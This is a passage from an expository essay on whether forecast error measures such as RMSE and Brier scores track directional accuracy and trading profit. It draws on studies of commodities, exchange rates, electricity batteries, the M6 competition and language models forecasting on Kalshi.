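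Most of this is a problem of scale that recalibration can fix, although they present it as a fault of such scores. In one of their examples, the forecast is a tenth of the true return plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its hit rate is 56%, but its RMSE is about 3% higher than a zero forecast's. The forecasts are 2.6 times the size that would minimize RMSE. Multiplying them all by 0.38 would bring RMSE about 2% below the zero forecast's without changing any of the predicted directions.

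Wan and colleagues produced a more extreme case with real data. They trained the same small neural network in different ways to predict hourly returns on 1,000 US shares, and measured the correlation between forecasts and returns across shares within each hour. Training on squared error gave a correlation of 0.046 and forecasts that varied 0.027 times as much as the returns. Training on correlation raised it to 0.124, but correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the forecasts, which now varied 25 times as much as the returns and had a mean squared error nearly a thousand times that of the network trained on squared error.

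By RMSE the second network is absurd, and by correlation it is much the better of the two. After ideal recalibration, the formulas suggest that its RMSE would be about 0.8% below the baseline's, compared with 0.1% for the network trained on squared error. (These are approximations, because the best scale differs from hour to hour.)

Wan and colleagues then trained on a mixture of the two targets, which kept the correlation at 0.126 and reduced the spread of the forecasts to 1.8 times that of the returns. Squared error is lowest when the spread is only 0.126 times that of the returns, the same number as the correlation, so the spread was still about 15 times too large. Wan and colleagues were aiming for a spread equal to that of the returns. The excess doesn't matter to someone who only needs to rank shares, but someone who needs the expected return on each share would have to shrink the forecasts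 first.

RMSE is much more informative when the target is more predictable. On changes in trading volume for the same 1,000 shares, the network trained on squared error reached a correlation of 0.53, which can lower RMSE by about 15% when the forecasts are scaled optimally.

### Zhang's formula for the hit rate and R²

The arcsine formula, which links the hit rate to R² through the correlation, assumes normal distributions. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R² and Directional Accuracy*, instead assumes that a forecaster is as likely to be right about the direction of a large move as of a small one.

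Let p be the hit rate, and suppose the forecaster knows nothing about the size of the next move. Every forecast then has the same size c, and only its sign changes. On a hit, the product of forecast and outcome is c times the size of the move, and on a miss it is minus that amount. The average product is therefore c(2p − 1)·E|y|, where E|y| is the average size of a move, and

MSE = E[y²] − 2c(2p − 1)·E|y| + c²

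This is lowest when c = (2p − 1)·E|y|. Substituting that value and comparing with the no-change forecast, whose MSE is E[y²], gives

R² = κ(2p − 1)², where κ = (E|y|)² / E[y²]

The constant κ measures how similar in size the moves are. It is 1 if they are all the same size and lower if a few are very large. For normally distributed returns, κ is 2/π, or about 0.64. It is lower for returns with more extreme days than a normal distribution would produce, and the examples below use 0.55 for such a market.

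Bold, the invented forecaster who always predicted a five-point move with the right sign, illustrates κ. For those eight price changes, κ is 0.82, which is exactly Bold's R² after ideal recalibration. Because Bold knew every direction but nothing about size, 18% of the squared error remains even after that recalibration.

At a hit rate of 55%, 2p − 1 is 0.1 and its square is 0.01. The best R² is then 0.55% if κ is 0.55 and 0.64% if returns are normally distributed, and RMSE falls by about 0.3% in both cases. If the average move is 1%, the forecasts that achieve this are ±0.1%. At the same hit rate and with κ at 0.55, forecasts of ±0.3% give an R² of −1.7%, and forecasts of ±1% give −44%.

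Knowledge of size can push R² above the formula. The following calculation shows by how much. Three forecasters each have a 55% hit rate on normally distributed returns, are equally reliable on large and small moves, and use their best scale:

| Size of the forecasts | R² |
|---|---|
| Random, unrelated to the size of the move | 0.41% |
| Always the same | 0.64% |
| Proportional to the actual size of the move | 1.00% |

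All three values are tiny. Nobody can predict the size of a move exactly, but volatility is partly predictable, so a good forecaster's result could fall between the last two rows.

Zhang's April 2026 revision of the paper, *A Nontrivial Upper Bound on the Out-of-Sample R² in Return Forecasting*, defines a "coin-flip oracle", a hypothetical forecaster with the same hit rate as a practical model but, in theory, a lower MSE. The oracle's R² is again a quadratic function of the hit rate, and the common models that Zhang tested stayed below it. This is a useful empirical regularity, but it can't hold for every possible forecast, because a forecaster could be right about all the large moves and wrong about many trivial ones. Cautious, for example, got only four of the eight directions right but had an R² of 0.28 because it was right about the two largest moves.

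### Why joint normality gives a higher R²

At the same hit rate, the two formulas give very different answers:

| Hit rate | R², Zhang's formula with κ = 0.55 | R², Zhang's formula with κ = 0.64 | R², joint normality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.39% |
| 55% | 0.55% | 0.64% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 70% | 8.8% | 10.2% | 34.5% |

The last two columns both have normally distributed outcomes, so fat tails cannot explain the gap between them. The main reason is that, under joint normality, forecasters are right more often when the move is large. A forecast that leans slightly in the right direction is easily knocked to the wrong side of zero when the outcome itself is close to zero, and less easily when the outcome is far from it. With an overall hit rate of 55%, the rates for moves of different sizes are:

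| Size of the move, in standard deviations | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.6% |
| 0.5 | 53.2% |
| 1 | 56.3% |
| 2 | 62.4% |
| 3 | 68.3% |

Large moves account for most of the squared error, so getting them right lowers RMSE more than the overall hit rate suggests. For weak forecasts, this multiplies R² by about 2.5. Varying the size of the forecasts, rather than always predicting the same size, raises R² by a further factor of about 1.6, because larger forecasts are more reliable under joint normality. Together, the two factors make R² almost four times as high.

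There is little evidence on which assumption fits real markets better. Pfeffer and colleagues trained models on 15-minute and hourly bitcoin returns and tested each on 2,000 later periods. Models trained on squared error had hit rates of 51.4% and 51.7% overall, but 49.9% and 48.5% on moves larger than one standard deviation. Joint normality would imply about 53% on those large moves. If anything, these results favour Zhang's assumption, but the large-move hit rates have standard errors of about two percentage points.

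The same study suggests that the pattern depends on how a model is trained. Pfeffer and colleagues designed a loss that barely penalises a forecast for being too large in the right direction. A model tuned on it predicted the direction of 56.1% of large 15-minute moves correctly, against 52.4% of all moves. At the hourly horizon the two rates were nearly equal. When they trained with the new loss but chose among the resulting models using a score based on absolute error, the forecasts shrank again and the hit rate on large moves fell back to about 50%. The 15-minute test covers only three weeks, and the researchers work for or with the Allora Foundation, which runs a forecasting network that could use the loss.

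*A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) offers some evidence that the sign and size of a return are not independent. It forecasts them with models that let one depend on the other. Over 487 out-of-sample forecasts, these models had a positive R² against the historical average regardless of the number of predictors, while linear regression had a negative R² in every case. The models also differ from linear regression in other ways, so the link between sign and size may not explain all of the improvement.

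### A negative R² beside a 55% hit rate

Suppose a forecaster has an R² of −2% and a hit rate of 55%. The forecasts had a larger squared error than a forecast of no change, so anyone who needs the expected size of the move should not use them as issued.

A forecaster with a negative R² can still have some skill at predicting direction. At this level of skill, the best possible R² is only about 0.5% to 2.4%, depending on which moves the forecaster gets right, and it turns negative if the forecasts are even slightly more than twice their best size. Zhang therefore expects a negative R² whenever a model with modest directional skill is less than optimal or the sample is noisy.

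Fitting a model reduces that small margin. As a rough rule, each coefficient estimated from n past cases lowers the expected out-of-sample R² by about 1/n. A regression with ten coefficients and a true R² of 0.55% therefore needs around 1,800 past cases to match the no-change forecast. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) gives more exact formulas that account for the sample size, the number of predictors, the true R² and how evenly the data are spread. Campbell and Thompson found that even a variable with a real and stable link to stock returns is quite likely to predict poorly out of sample for long periods.

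Pure noise that varies 14% as much as the market also has an R² of about −2%, so the negative R² is not a sign of hidden skill. Evidence of skill has to come from the hit rate, which must be checked against the base rate and sampling error. The 80% hit rate in *When Directional Accuracy Lies* failed the base-rate check. The correct calls in a genuine 55% hit rate can also be mostly on small moves, in which case the correlation may be close to zero or negative.

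A regression of the outcomes on the forecasts separates these possibilities better than R² does. The slope is 1/k, so a slope of 1 means the forecasts are the right size, and a slope between 0 and 0.5 means they contain information but are more than twice their best size. A slope that can't be distinguished from zero means there is no detectable straight-line relationship between forecast and outcome. If the slope is clearly positive, the forecaster can multiply future forecasts by it and test them on new data, though the improvement in RMSE may be too small to detect for years.

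## Do forecasts with lower RMSE earn more when people trade on them?

Profit-seeking firms pay for professional forecasts, even though RMSE and similar statistics often suggest that a naive rule would do about as well. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, argued that this may be reasonable, because such statistics may have little to do with the profit a forecast brings. Later tests on crops, currencies, electricity, shares and prediction markets mostly found a weak link between error and profit, although several were so small or noisy that they could have detected only a strong link.

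### Interest rates and national output

Leitch and Tanner judged forecasts of the interest rate on US Treasury bills (short-term government debt) by the profits from trading on the forecasts. They found only very weak relationships between profit and the usual error statistics. *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts* (Dorfman and McIntosh, 1997) reports that the correlation between profit and RMSE was not significant and was often positive, meaning that forecasts with larger errors tended to earn more. Directional accuracy was significantly correlated with profit.

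The trading rule explains part of this. Dorfman and McIntosh describe one of the 1991 rules as similar to their own, which buys one contract when the forecast is up, sells one when it is down, and otherwise holds the existing position. Such a rule ignores the size of the forecast, so hit rates should track its profit better than RMSE does. The correlation could also have the wrong sign if the forecasters who best predict direction make forecasts that are too large, as Bold did in the invented example.

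Dorfman and McIntosh report similar results from two earlier studies, which both found profit measures unrelated to the size of forecast errors. Figlewski and Urich studied forecasts of the money supply, and Hein and Spudeck studied the daily federal funds rate.

Leitch and Tanner suggested that, if their results were robust, least-squares regression might be the wrong tool for many studies of economic behaviour. I think that goes too far. Least squares also gives the linear forecast that correlates most strongly with the outcome in the data used to fit it, which makes it a reasonable starting point for predicting direction.

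Leitch and Tanner (1995), in *Professional economic forecasts*, extended the argument to forecasts of gross national product (GNP). Twenty years of evaluations had found professional forecasts little better than a no-change forecast or a simple statistical model. The professionals beat these cheaper alternatives on directional accuracy, which had no systematic relationship with the error measures used in the older studies. But GNP is not traded, so the 1995 study relies on the link between directional accuracy and profit that Leitch and Tanner had found for interest rates. Any hit rate on GNP also needs to be compared with the base rate, because output rises in most quarters.

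### Corn, soybeans and hogs

Dorfman and McIntosh calculated the dollar value of a given hit rate. They took the actual daily prices of corn and soybean futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a crop later at a price fixed now, and generated artificial forecasts with chosen hit rates. On each of 250 trading days, a random number determined whether the forecast was right. The imaginary trader always held one 5,000-bushel contract, either bought or sold, and paid $50 for each purchase and sale together. Dorfman and McIntosh simulated 5,000 years of trading at each hit rate.

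The table gives the results on 1988 prices for a trader who is almost indifferent to risk. Each figure is a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that the trader would value as highly as the uncertain profit. Because this trader hardly minds risk, the figures are close to the average profit.

| Hit rate | Corn | Soybeans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$6,181 | −$6,280 |
| 55% | −$1,699 | $6,421 |
| 60% | $2,503 | $18,775 |
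| 70% | $11,061 | $44,474 |
| 80% | $19,693 | $69,350 |
| 100% | $36,975 | $120,361 |

Trading costs account for nearly all of the loss at a 50% hit rate. Random forecasts change direction on about half of the 250 days, and 125 changes at $50 each come to $6,250. Corn breaks even at a hit rate of about 57% and soybeans at about 52.5%, so a forecaster who is right 55% of the time loses money on corn and makes money on soybeans. Each extra percentage point is worth about $860 on corn and $2,500 on soybeans. The soybean figure is higher because the value of a soybean contract moved much more from day to day.

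The simulation spreads correct forecasts randomly across large and small moves, so it doesn't cover forecasters who do better on the large ones. Its artificial forecasts have a direction but no size, so they have no RMSE, and the simulation can't show whether a lower RMSE would have earned more.

The hog-price test does compare the two. It used three sets of quarterly forecasts: one from an economic model, one from a time-series model, and one from experts at the University of Missouri. In each of 64 quarters from 1977 to 1992, an imaginary trader followed whichever forecaster had the best record over the previous four quarters, and bought or sold one contract. The average profit per quarter depended on how the trader defined the best record:

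| Forecaster chosen by | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Lowest past MSE | $341 |
| Highest past profit | $669 |
| Highest certainty equivalent | $669 to $911, depending on the trader's dislike of risk |

The evidence is weaker than Dorfman and McIntosh imply when they conclude that MSE is far inferior for this purpose. Quarterly profits had a standard deviation of roughly $2,100, so an average over 64 quarters has a standard error of about $260. The gap between choosing by MSE and choosing by profit is $328. The two methods probably led to the same trade in many quarters, so a quarter-by-quarter comparison would be more precise, but the paper doesn't give one. The $911 is also the best of eight results for different levels of risk aversion.

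Four quarters is also a very short record. Forecasters' MSEs over one year are a weak guide to which of them will be more accurate in the next quarter, let alone which will earn more, so the test's result may reflect the short record as much as the use of MSE.

### Forecasts of exchange rates

Exchange rates are close to a random walk, so the no-change forecast is very hard to beat on squared error. *Heterogeneous Expectations and Tests of Efficiency in the Yen/Dollar Forward Exchange Rate* (Elliott and Ito, 1998) tests whether it is equally hard to beat on profit, using yen/dollar forecasts collected from 42 companies every two weeks from May 1985 to May 1996. At the one-month horizon, the standard deviation of each company's errors was 1% to 38% larger than that of the no-change forecast.

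The trading rule uses the forward rate, the price agreed today for exchanging currencies on a later date. A company buys dollars forward if it expects the dollar to end above the forward rate and sells them forward if it expects the dollar to end below it. Even the no-change forecast leads to trades under this rule, because today's rate usually differs from the forward rate.

The no-change forecast lost about 0.1% per one-month contract. Only 2 of the 42 companies earned less than it did at one month and at three months, and none did at six months. Its lower squared error therefore had no value to a trader. But the companies' profits were small and variable. At three months, five made statistically significant profits and two made significant losses, and at six months none made a significant profit.

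A simple regression, fitted only on data available at the time, did better than the best company at every horizon. At six months the standard deviation of its errors was 16% larger than the no-change forecast's, yet it was right about direction 72% of the time and earned 4.3% per contract. The base rate matters here as well, because buying dollars forward every time lost 3.5% on average, and selling them every time would therefore have earned 3.5%. Elliott and Ito point out that to choose that strategy, a trader would have had to know beforehand which currency was going to rise.

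In *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading*, Moosa and Vaz (2015) fitted two models from economic theory and one purely statistical model to 45 currency pairs. Profit was more strongly correlated with directional accuracy than with the size of the forecast errors.

They also argue that a correct direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade. For example, suppose a dollar costs 100 yen today, the forward rate is 98 and the forecast is 99. The forecast is for a fall, but the trader buys dollars forward because 99 is more than 98. If the dollar then rises to 101, the forecast had the wrong direction and the trader gains 3 yen per dollar. If it falls to 97, the forecast had the right direction and the trader loses 1. The trade makes money when the forecast and the later exchange rate are on the same side of the forward rate. A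 hit rate measured from today's exchange rate only approximates how often that happens.

### Batteries in three electricity markets

The owner of a large battery can buy electricity in the cheapest hour of the day and sell it in the most expensive. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (Serafin and Nitka, 2025) simulated this strategy to compare seven forecasting methods in Germany, Spain and New England from 2021 to 2024. All seven used the same kind of regression and differed only in which past days they fitted it to and whether they averaged several forecasts. The simulated battery lost 10% of the energy when charging and 10% when discharging, and traded only when the predicted margin was at least 50 euros.

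One method, which fits the regression to the past days most similar to the day ahead and averages the results for several sample sizes, had the lowest RMSE in 11 of the 12 combinations of market and year. It never had the highest total profit. Serafin and Nitka compared each method's improvement in RMSE with its improvement in profit, taking as their reference the plain regression on the latest 728 days:

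- In Germany they saw no correlation between the two.
- In Spain a link was visible, but lower RMSE did not guarantee higher profit. In 2023 the method based on the 182 most similar days had a 4% lower RMSE than the plain regression and earned 24% less.
- In New England there was also a partial link, with more exceptions. In 2023 averaging forecasts from six fitting periods reduced RMSE by 10% and profit by 26%.

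A single year is a short test, however. Combining the four years, by adding up the profits and averaging the squared errors, gives RMSE a better record:

| Method | Germany: RMSE | Profit (€) | Spain: RMSE | Profit (€) | New England: RMSE | Profit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar days, averaged | 31.5 | 57,918 | 20.5 | 11,250 | 15.3 | 2,938 |
| 182 most similar days | 32.1 | 58,282 | 21.5 | 9,584 | 15.5 | 2,574 |
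| 364 most similar days | 33.6 | 58,167 | 21.6 | 10,909 | 15.9 | 2,864 |
| All days, weighted by similarity | 34.0 | 57,333 | 21.5 | 11,629 | 15.9 | 2,788 |
| Average of 6 fitting periods | 32.7 | 58,058 | 20.9 | 11,165 | 16.2 | 2,724 |
| Average of 673 fitting periods | 33.9 | 57,284 | 21.3 | 11,707 | 16.3 | 2,636 |
| Latest 728 days | 37.3 | 55,331 | 22.6 | 9,573 | 16.9 | 2,424 |

The plain regression had the highest RMSE and the lowest profit in all three markets. In New England the method with the lowest RMSE also earned the most. The rank correlation between low RMSE and high profit is 0.71 in Germany, 0.68 in Spain and 0.64 in New England. With only seven methods, none of these correlations is statistically significant, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that error has no bearing on profit. RMSE was a reliable guide to the worst method but a poor guide to the best. In Germany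 the choice among the other six methods hardly mattered, because their profits were within 2% of each other.

Much of what RMSE measures is irrelevant to a battery operator, who needs to know only which hours will be cheap and which expensive. If every price forecast for tomorrow is 20 euros too high, the RMSE is much worse, but the same two hours still look best for buying and selling. The predicted margin changes by only about 4 euros, which affects the decision to trade only on days when the margin is close to the threshold.

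Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices*, give a theoretical reason to expect battery profits to distinguish poorly between good and bad forecasts, because two forecasts that lead to trading in the same hours earn the same money, however else they differ. They also show that dishonest forecasts can be rewarded under a popular strategy in which the trader sets a maximum buying price and a minimum selling price from the forecast's range of likely prices. If the forecast is honest and prices in different hours are independent, limits that each have a 90% chance of being met let 81% of trades go through. Someone who exaggerates the uncertainty gets looser limits, completes more trades, and can earn more than someone with a perfect forecast.

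### The M6 competition

In the M6 competition, which ran from March 2022 to early 2023, teams submitted both forecasts and investments over 12 four-week rounds, with $300,000 in prizes. They could choose from 100 assets, half of them US shares and half exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

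Teams did not forecast returns directly. For each asset they gave the probability that its return would rank in the lowest fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on up to the highest. The score for one asset was

RPS = (1/5) Σ (Fⱼ − Qⱼ)²

where Fⱼ is the forecast probability of finishing in one of the lowest j fifths, and Qⱼ is 1 if the asset did and 0 if it didn't. This ranked probability score is therefore a mean squared error on probabilities. Lower is better, and giving each fifth a 20% chance scores 0.16 on average. The investment score was the return divided by the standard deviation of daily returns, which is a Sharpe ratio with a safe rate of zero.

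Across the 138 teams that submitted forecasts of their own, the correlation between forecasting and investment scores was 0.04. With no relationship, a sample of that size would typically give a correlation within about 0.09 of zero, so the result rules out a strong link but not a weak one. Of the 163 teams on the main leaderboard, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark and 47 beat the investment benchmark, which held all the assets equally. Eleven teams beat both, about as many as would be expected if success at one were unrelated to success at the other.

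Makridakis and colleagues found a much higher correlation, 0.7, among the 20% of teams that ranked highest on forecasting and investment combined. That figure is hard to interpret because selecting teams on a combination of two scores can itself create a correlation between the scores. Among the top teams on forecasting alone or on investment alone, the correlations were close to zero or negative.

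The low correlation between forecast and investment scores is weaker evidence against accurate forecasts than it seems, because many teams did not base their portfolios on their forecasts. The organisers compared each team's investments with the ranks it had predicted, and classed some teams as "disconnected" or as investing in the opposite direction. If the two submissions are unrelated, a low correlation between their scores doesn't measure the value of acting on a good forecast. Many submissions were also out of date, since only 26 of the 163 teams sent new ones in every round and 39 never changed their first.

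The scoring rule weakens the link further because it rewards teams for knowing how much an asset will move, even if they don't know which way. Suppose half the assets are volatile, with a 30% chance of finishing in the top fifth and a 30% chance of finishing in the bottom fifth, while the other half have a 10% chance of each. A team that knew only this could use it to limit risk, but not to choose between buying and selling. It would still score 0.156 instead of 0.160, an improvement of 2.8%. None of the 11 teams that beat both benchmarks improved on the forecasting benchmark by more than 2.2%.

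### AI forecasters on prediction markets

Prediction markets make it easy to compare error with profit, because each price is a forecast. On Kalshi, a US exchange, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on Kalshi events, counting some more than once at different settings. Each model received the same news and market prices. The test covered 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sport.

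The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Returns are those of an imaginary bettor who spent $1 in each market on whichever side was priced below the model's probability. The ranks below are out of 24 because they include the market's own prices as a forecaster.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank | Return on $1 | Rank |
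|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 1 | $0.94 | 6 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 3 | $0.90 | 10 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 6 | $0.86 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | $0.98 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | $0.97 | 2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 20 | $0.81 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | $0.88 | 14 |

Across all 23 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and return is only about 0.15. The most accurate model ranked sixth on returns, and the least accurate one earned more than Grok-4. The paper's main table shows only five of the models, and the correlation among those five is 0.7, which makes the relationship look much stronger than it is across the full set.

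The ranking by return is much less certain than the ranking by Brier score. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.1's return runs from $0.89 to $1.08, which includes the returns of half of the other 22 models. Every model lost money on average. Betting on the market's own prices also lost 10 cents on the dollar, so fees and trading spreads may account for much of the loss. The paper also gives Sharpe ratios, which rank OpenAI's o3 first and Claude Opus 4.1 14th, but these are misleading when every model loses money. Dividing a loss by a larger standard deviation brings it closer to zero, so if two models have the same average loss, the one with more variable returns gets the better ratio.

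Yang and colleagues explain the disagreement with an example. An event has a true probability of 60%, and the market price is 50 cents. One forecaster says 45% and another says 90%. The 45% forecast is closer to the truth and has the lower expected squared error, 0.26 against 0.33. But it is below the market price, so a trader who follows it bets against the event and loses 10 cents per contract on average. A trader who follows the 90% forecast bets on the event and gains 10 cents per contract on average.

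Returns from trading with real money depend partly on trading conditions as well as on the quality of the forecasts. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January to March 2026, and each lost between 16% and 31%. The same six lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket, another exchange, where they started four weeks later and could search all the markets, whereas on Kalshi they had a fixed list.

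### When lower error does pay

There is one way of trading that turns lower squared error into profit by simple algebra. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show that the trader has to bet in proportion to the disagreement with the market. Let q be the market price, p the forecast and y the outcome. Someone who buys 2(p − q) contracts, or sells them if the number is negative, makes a profit of

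2(p − q)(y − q) = [(y − q)² − (y − p)²] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the market's squared error minus the forecaster's. The last term can't be negative. So a forecaster with a lower mean squared error than the market over any set of contracts makes money on them before costs, provided that the trades don't move the price much.

The algebra works just as well for price changes. If the baseline is no change, a trader who holds 2f units earns

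2f·y = [y² − (y − f)²] + f²

The average profit is the no-change forecast's MSE minus the forecaster's, plus the average squared forecast. For the four invented forecasts:

| Forecast | Reduction in MSE from no change | Average squared forecast | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.06 | 0.44 | 1.50 |
| Bold | −7.50 | 25.00 | 17.50 |
| Small-moves | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Shifted | −12.25 | 19.75 | 7.50 |

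Under this trading rule, any forecast with a lower MSE than the no-change forecast makes a profit, as Cautious did. The other three also made a profit, despite having a higher MSE. Forecasts can rank differently on profit than on MSE, partly because larger forecasts lead to larger trades and so to more risk. But if two forecasts have the same average squared size, the one with the lower MSE always earns more.

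The guarantee doesn't hold when someone trades a fixed amount each time. Suppose a price rises by 3 and then falls by 1 four times, and the forecasts are +2 followed by four of +0.1. The squared errors add up to 5.84, compared with 13 for a forecast of no change. Someone who buys one unit every time gains 3 and loses 4, for a net loss of 1. Someone who trades in proportion to the forecasts, buying two units for each point of predicted rise, earns 11.2. Most of the studies above used fixed stakes or rules that made little use of the size of the forecast, so they weren't designed to reward forecasters for knowing when to be confident.

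Gu and colleagues tested their method on thousands of AI forecasts and report that it was the only strategy that reliably made a profit from accurate forecasts. Simpler approaches, such as betting on the outcome with the biggest gap between forecast and price, can lose money even when the forecaster has a lower squared error than the market. A month of trading with real money on Kalshi also gave encouraging results, but that is a short trial, and one of the researchers works for Kalshi's research arm.

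Lower error also went with higher profit in the 2024 US elections. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), the ranking by profit matched the ranking by Brier score for the national presidential race and the battleground states. Exchanges came first, bookmakers second and models based on opinion polls last. None of the models would have made money trading against Kalshi in any group of presidential contests. In the Senate races, the models and the market largely agreed, so there were few opportunities to trade and returns were close to zero. The match between the two rankings is weaker evidence than the number of contests suggests, because the battleground states tend to swing together and one national result decided most of the bets.

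The evidence supports using squared error to reject a clearly inferior forecast, such as the plain regression in the electricity study, and to check whether a forecaster has beaten the market price. It gives little support for choosing between good forecasters by small differences in RMSE. Someone who trades fixed amounts should compare the profits from the trades each forecaster would have led to, over a period long enough for the difference to exceed its standard error. In the hog-price test, even 16 years of quarterly trades may not have been enough.

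## How far can trading returns be trusted as a score?

A trading return depends on the forecast, the rule that turns it into trades, the cost of trading, and the trading period. The return is enough for an investor who only wants to know whether a strategy made money, but anyone judging the forecaster has to separate the forecast's contribution from that of the other three, which can be hard even with decades of data.

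### The same forecasts under different rules

Bold and Cautious, two of the invented forecasters, earned 14 and 6 points when they traded one unit at a time. Suppose each now holds one unit for every point it forecasts, so Cautious buys half a unit on a forecast of +0.5 and Bold always trades five. Suppose also that every unit bought or sold costs half a point, including in the trade that closes the final position.

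| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| One unit: total return | 14 | 6 |
| One unit: total return after costs | 6 | 1 |
| One unit: Sharpe ratio before costs | 2.11 | 0.42 |
| Proportional: total return | 70 | 6 |
| Proportional: total return after costs | 30 | 2.5 |
| Proportional: Sharpe ratio before costs | 2.11 | 0.52 |

Before costs, changing the trading rule raises Bold's return from just over twice Cautious's to almost 12 times, although the forecasts are the same. Most of the increase comes from Bold's larger positions. Their size doesn't affect the Sharpe ratio, because holding five units instead of one multiplies both the average return and its standard deviation by five. Cautious's Sharpe ratio improves because proportional trading puts more money on the two largest moves, and Cautious got both right.

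Trading costs most hurt forecasters who often change direction. Small-moves earned 2 points before costs but would lose 4 after them. Returns also depend on the period chosen. With one-unit trades, Cautious made its entire profit in periods 5 and 6 and broke even over the other six.

### Sixteen years to confirm a Sharpe ratio of 0.5

If returns are independent from year to year and the annual Sharpe ratio is S, the average return over T years is S·√T standard errors from zero. Reaching two standard errors therefore takes (2/S)² years:

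| Annual Sharpe ratio | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |

After 16 years, a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has only about an even chance of passing this test. It needs about 32 years for an 80% chance. Trading more often reduces the time needed only if it raises the annual Sharpe ratio.

A backtest simulates a strategy on past prices, and overfitting usually inflates its Sharpe ratio. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan, 2025) calculates how much of the ratio remains on new data when the forecasts come from a linear regression. On new data, the extra profit from fitting noise averages zero, but errors in the coefficients still add risk, so the Sharpe ratio falls below even what the true coefficients would have given.

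A strategy keeps more of its backtested Sharpe ratio on new data if the backtest is long and the true ratio is high, and less if it uses many assets and signals. In a simulation modelled on commodity futures, a strategy with a ten-year backtest kept 30% of its Sharpe ratio on average, below the common rule of thumb of 50%. At that rate, a backtested ratio of 1 becomes 0.3, which would take about 44 years to confirm. The simulated model had many parameters, and a simpler one would lose less. But the calculation covers only one strategy, and a larger discount is needed if someone tries many and reports the best.

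### Tactics in the M6 contest

In a contest, trades may also reflect tactics for winning. Forecasting and investment scores had almost no correlation in the M6 competition, which paid its investment prizes by rank, to the top five teams overall and the top three in each quarter. *M6 investment challenge* (Staněk, 2025) found that teams with a higher proportion of short positions, which are bets that an asset's price will fall, were more than eight times as likely to reach a top rank.

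To explain why, Staněk (2024), in the preprint of *M6 Investment Challenge*, built a model of the contest. In the model, 162 teams pick portfolios at random from 100 assets with the same expected return, slightly favouring long positions, which are bets that an asset's price will rise. Another team chooses its share of short positions before each of the 12 rounds, based on how far it is from the leader and how many rounds remain. Staněk found this team's best choices by solving the last round first and working backwards.

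This team can't predict returns, but its short positions help because they make its results differ from everyone else's. A team that holds much the same assets as its rivals rises and falls with them, so it rarely overtakes many of them at once. The best plan is to start mostly short and stay short when well behind. Once ahead, the team should switch to long positions, because a rival with similar holdings will find it hard to catch up.

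| Team in the model | Average investment score | Chance of first place |
|---|---|---|
| Random portfolio | 3.0 | 0.6% |
| Equal amounts of every asset | 6.4 | 0.1% |
| Some real ability to predict returns | 11.8 | 1.5% |
| Plays for first place | −6.8 | 1.9% |

The team that plays for first place has the best chance of winning despite having the worst average score, and it finishes near the bottom unusually often. When Staněk resampled the actual M6 returns and portfolios instead, the team's chance of winning rose to 5.9%, though this may partly reflect that year's weak markets.

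The real results fit the model. Teams held about three-quarters of their positions long, but teams with an above-median share of long positions took only one of the 25 top-five places across the quarterly and overall rankings. Teams with many short positions were also common at the bottom. Their advantage in reaching the top five appeared whether the market rose or fell, so it wasn't simply a reward for predicting a fall. These results don't prove that teams chose short positions for tactical reasons, although the runner-up in the combined forecasting and investment ranking described adjusting risk in response to the leaderboard.

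The returns gave little evidence of skill. Staněk tested whether all the teams could have had the same expected Sharpe ratio and got a p-value of 0.926, so the differences between them were no larger than chance would produce. But a single year is too short to rule out skill. Even the skilled team in the model, whose average score was nearly twice that of holding every asset equally, had only a 15% chance of reaching the top ten.

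Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking M6 Competitors*, also found no convincing sign of skill. They compared each team's returns with seven market indices and calculated its alpha, the average return that the indices don't explain. Alpha was positive for 58 of 161 teams but not statistically significant for any of them, even when it was almost 30% a year. An investor who moved each month to the previous month's ten best teams would have lost 15.3%, while one who moved to the ten worst would have gained 4.4%. Fees of 1% of assets a year plus 10% of profits would have lowered the median team's Sharpe ratio from −0.17 to −0.27.

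### Did the very large models learn to predict returns?

A strategy can earn a good return over many decades without having learned anything from the data. A dispute over this possibility began when Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that models with more parameters than observations predict stock returns better than simple ones. Their most striking model forecast the monthly return of the US stock market from 15 variables, including dividend yields, interest rates and the market's own last return. It converted these into 12,000 "random Fourier features" (sines and cosines of random combinations of the variables) and estimated a coefficient for each from only the last 12 months of data.

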